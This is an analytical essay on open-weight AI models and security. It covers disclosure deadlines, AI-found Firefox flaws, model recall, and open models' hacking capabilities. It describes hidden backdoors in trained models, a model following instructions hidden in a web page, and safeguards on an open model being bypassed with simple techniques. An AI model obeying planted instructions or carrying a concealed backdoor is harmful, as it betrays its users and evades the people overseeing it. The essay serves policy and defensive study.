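Other departures favor attackers, whether or not the code is open. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one bug and can expect to find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours removes about 1,000 bugs, so the chance of having removed the bug the attacker found is about 0.1%. Delays in installing fixes also help attackers. When Anderson wrote, most attacks over networks used flaws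 for which a fix was already available.

Open-weight models break the assumption about immediate repair most severely, because the developer can't fix copies that other people have downloaded. Attackers may not need to search for a flaw, since they can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The equivalence result therefore gives little support to the idea that releasing weights is neutral for security, though it applies much better to the ordinary software around a model.

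### What AI found in old public code

Firefox is a good test of the many-eyes argument, because its code has been public for more than twenty years and Mozilla pays bounties to outsiders who find flaws in it. Mozilla paid 31 bounties in the first quarter of 2025, according to its *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q1* (2025). Most of the reports concerned minor or moderate flaws, such as those that allowed imitation of part of the browser's interface.

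In February 2026 Anthropic sent Mozilla a first set of flaws that its AI models had found, each with a test that reproduced the problem. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) counted more than a dozen confirmed security issues, and Mozilla's engineers then found dozens more. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) attributed 22 security fixes in one Firefox release to the work with Claude Opus 4.6. It attributed 271 fixes in an April release to a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview.

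Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Only 41 of the 423 came from outside reports. One flaw was 15 years old, another was 20, and a third had escaped years of fuzzing, in which a program feeds software unusual inputs to try to make it fail.

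The engineers built a system that prompted a model to look for a bug in a particular file and write a test to prove the bug was real. The tests were essential because earlier models had produced too many false alarms. The engineers then had to remove duplicates, judge severity and write the fixes, and more than 100 people contributed code.

Firefox has several layers of defence, so attackers usually have to combine flaws to take over someone's computer, even when one of the bugs is rated high severity. Some of those layers held, and the logs contained many failed attempts at a kind of attack that had worked for human researchers before Mozilla changed the browser's design to prevent it.

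Anthropic reported similar discoveries elsewhere, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, nearly all of them without human guidance. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* also lists a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video tool.

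Human reviewers had clearly done worse than Raymond's slogan implied. Yet Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the bugs, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. That suggests people were capable of finding the bugs, but there were too few experts and they had too little time. Raymond was closer to right about what enough skilled attention could achieve than about how much of it public code would attract.

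Much of that attention now comes from AI, and it depends on who has the best models. When Mythos Preview found the flaws in Firefox's open code, it was a closed model that Anthropic had made available to only a handful of organisations. Mozilla did not need to publish the code for this, since the owner of a closed program can run a model on its own code in private. Openness matters more for outsiders because it lets them search code that its owner has neglected, whether to report the flaws or exploit them.

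Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, expects defenders to gain in the end. Attackers have benefited from bugs that only people could find, because an attacker could spend months of expensive work on a single bug. If machines can find every such bug cheaply, defenders can remove them first. This depends on the supply of bugs running out, which Holley thinks will happen. But in Anderson's example of a million rare bugs, fixing 271 would hardly slow an attacker. A sustained fall in the number of flaws that capable new models find would support Holley's view. Mozilla's engineers wrote that they had not yet exhausted the supply.

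### What a reader of weights can see

A programmer can see a missing length check in the source code, but a model's weights contain no lines of code to inspect. The weights produce each answer together, and usually no single number stands for a rule or a fact. So people who want to find a model's faults mostly have to run it and watch what it does, or study the patterns of activity inside it.

Even a developer with the weights, code and training data has trouble explaining how a model works. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team said that it had proved difficult to give a complete account of a model's internal mechanisms. The team reported more success in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, but the team didn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. If developers with full access can't explain a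 model completely, outsiders won't be able to do so just by inspecting its published weights.

Deliberate sabotage can be harder to detect. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can hide a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will reveal. The model behaves normally unless someone with a secret key makes a slight change to its input. For some simple kinds of model, inspectors cannot detect the backdoor even with the weights and the training data. A half-second delay led Freund to the xz backdoor, but a backdoor of this kind need not leave such a clue. The proof for inspectors with full access doesn't cover today's large language models, and ordinary faults are not designed to escape detection. But the proof does show that access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee that people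 can find everything hidden in it.

Openness has nevertheless made some research possible. Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives the example of OLMo, the fully open model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers added new information to its training data and studied how the model memorised and forgot it. In an experiment of this kind, published in 2024, Hoyeon Chang and colleagues took copies of OLMo that Ai2 had saved at different points in training. They resumed training on the original data, mixed with passages about invented facts that the model could not have learned earlier. Each time the model was trained on a passage, it became better at recalling the facts, then gradually lost them as training continued. It forgot faster when the researchers had repeated identical passages, which may help explain why removing duplicates from training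 data improves models.

The final weights alone would not have been enough for this experiment. The researchers also needed the saved copies, the training code and the data itself. A description of the data, the minimum that the OSI's definition requires, would not have let them resume the same training. Other kinds of scrutiny need less:

| What outsiders want to do | What they need |
|---|---|
| Look for requests that get past a model's safeguards | Access to a hosted model, if the provider allows such tests |
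| See whether further training removes the safeguards | The weights, or a provider that offers fine-tuning |
| Study the activity inside the model | The weights, or special access from the provider |
| Check whether an answer copies a training document | The training data |
| Follow how a model learns and forgets new facts | The training data, training code and saved copies |

A provider could let selected researchers do all of this on its own computers without publishing anything. Chang and colleagues' experiment did not require a public release. But the provider would choose the researchers and the questions, and could end the work if it disliked the results. Other scientists could not repeat the work without the same permission. With an open-weight model, anyone can do the work in the first three rows without asking, but they can do the work in the last two only if the developer also publishes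 the data.

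## After a flaw is found: disclosure, repair and recall

### From secrecy to deadlines

In the early 1990s, people who found a flaw in software mostly reported it in private to the maker or to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC generally published nothing until a fix existed, so companies had little reason to hurry. Impatient researchers turned to a mailing list called Bugtraq, where they posted full details and often working attack code. This practice, known as full disclosure, embarrassed companies into acting, but attackers learned of each flaw on the same day as the company.

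Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately and sets a date for publishing it. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", according to Government Technology. He also thought CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both camps.

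CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes the steps:

1. A researcher reports the flaw to CERT/CC in private.
2. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case.
3. It tries to contact the software's maker and passes the report on.
4. It plans to publish 45 days after it first tried to make contact.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows publication before its 45-day deadline if attackers are already using the flaw, and after it if the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC sets a deadline because researchers who see no prospect of responsible publication often publish on their own to force the maker to act. It rejects a shorter deadline because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet.

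Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gave makers 90 days to release a fix. If they met that deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the fix, so that users had time to install it. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a fix released on day 47 and details published on day 77. If attackers were already exploiting the flaw, makers had seven days instead of 90.

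Even a prompt fix may not reach users. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, described a delay that starts before users can install the fix. For example, a chip maker may have repaired its driver, but the companies that build the chip into their products haven't yet adopted the repair. In July 2025 the team began to announce, within about a week of reporting each flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, but it withheld the technical details. Companies that use the affected product in their own could then ask for the fix.

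### How AI shortened the deadlines

AI has undermined two assumptions behind these waiting periods: that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime, and that attackers need time to work out a flaw from its fix. Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Attackers can use the same kind of AI model to compare the old and new versions of a program and see almost at once what the fix changed, so the extra 30 days no longer protect anyone.

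On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped them. It now publishes 90 days after the report, whatever the maker has done, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The change helps fast companies at first and then becomes severe:

| Maker releases a fix on | Old rule (90+30) | 90 days | 60 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 47 | Public on day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, before the fix |
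| Day 83 | Public on day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar cut. For flaws that Anthropic reports from January 2027, makers will have 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days otherwise, instead of 90. The company said that different finders were discovering the same flaws more often as models improved.

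As a hypothetical example, if an outsider has a 0.1% chance of finding a given flaw on any one day, the chance of an outsider finding it within 90 days is about 9%. If the daily chance is 1%, the 90-day chance is about 60%, and a 30-day deadline reduces it to 26%.

That arithmetic helps users only if software makers can work faster. Makers warned Project Zero that some of them might give up on a deadline they could not meet, or might fix the reported flaws ahead of worse ones. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) presents the software company Red Hat's argument that AI's speed should not override a process built on people and trust. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's plan lets a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Mozilla could put more than 100 people to work on Firefox's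 backlog, which a project with two volunteers can't do. Anthropic does promise to send a suggested patch where it can and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports.

### When disclosure helps defenders

All these rules assume that publishing a flaw sooner or later does more good than harm. The legal scholar Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asked when that is true. He noticed that computer experts say there is "no security through obscurity" while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. His model sorts disclosures by how much they help each side:

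| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source | Public domain |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing | Military |

An army that published a map of its minefields would help the enemy and learn almost nothing in return. Software is usually different because attackers can easily repeat their attempts. A hidden mine surprises the first soldier who steps on it, but someone who can probe a firewall thousands of times will learn how it works even if its design is secret. The same is true of an AI model's safeguards, unless a provider notices the attempts and closes the account. Swire did not think this difference settled the matter for open source. Its supporters assume that disclosure tells attackers little they didn't know, improves the design of defences and spreads those defences to other people, but he argued that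 in practice one or more of these assumptions often fails.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines how AI researchers borrowed from software security. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Two master's students rebuilt the model and published it to show that the delay was futile. One of them pointed out that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month.

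Both sides had borrowed a rule that works for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only full remedy was to replace the system, lock by lock. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

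Disclosure is most likely to favor defenders when a fix exists, costs little and reaches the people at risk. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software. They did not consider the other benefits of openness, which might still outweigh the loss of security.

The argument that AI tends to exploit social habits applies less well to hacking, the danger that dominated the debate in 2026, because when a model finds a flaw in a browser, the browser's maker also gets the chance to repair it. The argument applies better to biology, where there may be no quick repair.

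### One flaw in three products

A malicious web page could exploit a mistake in a browser's code to send the user's private files to a stranger. The same could happen with an AI model that reads web pages for its user, if the model follows instructions hidden in the page.

| | Browser | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can fix it** | The maker, or anyone with the skill if the code is open | The provider | The developer, for new downloads; whoever runs a copy, for that copy |
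| **How fast** | Days or weeks, then as fast as users update | Perhaps hours for a new filter, longer for retraining | The same work, then as fast as each operator switches |
| **Old copies** | Most disappear through automatic updates | Out of use once the provider replaces the model | Keep running until their operators replace them |

Repairs are fastest for a hosted model, but its users depend entirely on the provider to make them. A hospital that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can add a filter the same afternoon without asking anyone.

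Old software also stays in use. In January 2017, almost three years after OpenSSL's developers released the fix for Heartbleed, the search engine Shodan still found nearly 200,000 internet services exposed to it. For a flaw like this one, a browser and a downloaded model differ only in degree. The flaw harms the people running old copies, who want to be safe, so better update systems for models would help them.

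If the flaw is instead that the model helps people break into computer networks when it should refuse, the person running the old copy is the attacker, who has reason to keep it, so even a perfect update system wouldn't help. This differs in kind from a browser flaw, because leaving Firefox unpatched doesn't give its user power over anyone else. Protection has to come from securing the networks the model might attack or, if the flaw helps someone make a biological weapon, from vaccines and hospitals.

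### The case for being able to recall a model

The best reason to keep a model hosted is that nobody knows on the day of release everything it can do. Users find new abilities for months afterwards by giving it better tools or asking in better ways. A provider that learns something alarming can add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who releases weights loses these options permanently. A mistaken release can't be undone, whereas a mistaken decision to wait delays the benefits by some months.

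The signatories of the July 2026 letter conceded that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. In software, defenders can often respond to a new danger within weeks. Amodei's worry about biology is serious because defence there could take years, and the damage might be done long before any repair was ready.

Krikorian replies that providers can cut off only their own customers. He adds that most of the laboratories releasing the strongest open weights are beyond the reach of the US government, and that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, already holds two million open models.

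Krikorian's reply is right about abilities that open models already have, because cutting a criminal off from a hosted model achieves little if an equally good one is free to download. It is less convincing about abilities that only hosted models have. A criminal who wants those must become a customer or steal someone's account, and the provider can then monitor the account and intervene. The strength of his reply therefore depends on how far open models lag behind hosted ones.

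In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked critics to name a specific threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, and show what risk open models add and how hard it is to defend against. Most of the studies they reviewed had skipped some of these steps. They found a substantial added risk from open image generators, which people use to make sexual images of others without consent. They judged the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low at the time, partly because defenders could use the same tools.

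Their test is better than vague alarm, but its result depends on the baseline. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and wanted researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make.

### What open-weight models could do in 2026

By mid-2026 the judgement of low added risk in hacking was out of date. In July, AISI reported that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on its hacking tests, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer simulated attacks it matched a model from November 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's testing centre, CAISI, also compared the model's hacking ability to that of Opus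 4.6.

Kimi K3 was stronger but well behind the leaders. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test with 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

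GLM-5.3 followed in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for Anthropic, likened the model's ability to build complete attacks to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the scores as 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular was less impressed, with GLM-5.3 completing three of its 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, though this was still the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

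Safeguards did little to narrow the difference in access. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but AISI had also found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of earlier open models. Price also matters. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. It estimated that the same attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is less capable.

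There is less evidence of actual harm. Citing an article by Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, Blanco reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after Z.ai released its weights. At the end of October, after a run of critical flaws nicknamed "Black October", *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) said that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. That doesn't tell us how much open models contributed. The earlier lack of attributed attacks isn't very reassuring either, because nobody can monitor what people do with their own copies of a model.

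There is also some evidence of benefits to defenders. In an opinion article, *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, Wei (2026) credits a Chinese model with stopping an attack on Hugging Face. One incident can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, but it supports the letter's claim that defenders sometimes need a model they control.

Keeping the best models closed gives defenders a head start of only months. In software, that head start is valuable. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders used early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar. Krikorian is right that the provider's control loses most of its effect after that. In biology, a few months might be too short to matter, but hacking tests don't measure how far open models lag there.

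### Adapting the norms to AI

Z.ai borrowed from coordinated disclosure. The company said GLM-5.3 was so good at exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, and that the company then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. Two weeks is less than half the shortest deadline that Project Zero plans to give a company for a single flaw, and a model that can find many flaws seems to call for a longer delay. Testing before release is also useful only if a bad result can change the decision, and Z.ai published a model whose safeguards outsiders soon found easy to bypass.

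Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a fuller system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They observed that people who find flaws in general-purpose AI often have nowhere suitable to report them and may fear legal action from the provider. They made three proposals:

- a standard form for reporting AI flaws, with rules of conduct for researchers;
- reporting programmes that cover many kinds of flaw, with legal protection for people who test in good faith;
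- a shared system for passing each report to everyone it affects, since the same flaw may occur in several companies' models.

The third would help most with open-weight models, because a report to the original developer doesn't reach the businesses running copies. It would help with flaws that harm the user, like the malicious web page, but not when the person running the copy wants the flaw to stay. It would also be hard to decide when a flaw is fixed, since a retrained model may refuse one wording of a request and accept another. Project Zero has found this so hard even with ordinary software that its new deadlines no longer depend on it.

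If developers can't repair a model after release, they can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it beforehand. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed documents on topics related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and the models did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose safeguards were added after training.

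The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was supplied to them, for example through a search tool. They were also small, and a larger model may be able to infer more from the harmless biology left in its training data. Filtering looks less promising against hacking, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn.

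Modular training aims to avoid that sacrifice by confining dangerous knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can remove before publishing the rest. Anthropic named recent research on it with AE Studio, a technology company, among the promising ways to make open weights safer. Igor Shilov and colleagues tested a related method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), on a small model trained on Wikipedia. After they removed the part that held its knowledge of biology, restoring that knowledge took seven times as many steps of further training as it did with an unlearning method applied to a finished model. The method also coped better than filtering when some documents were mislabeled, which matters because nobody can sort billions of documents perfectly. But a small model's knowledge of biology is very different from a large model's ability to help make a weapon. Seven times as much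 work also may not stop a determined attacker if restoring the knowledge takes little effort to begin with.
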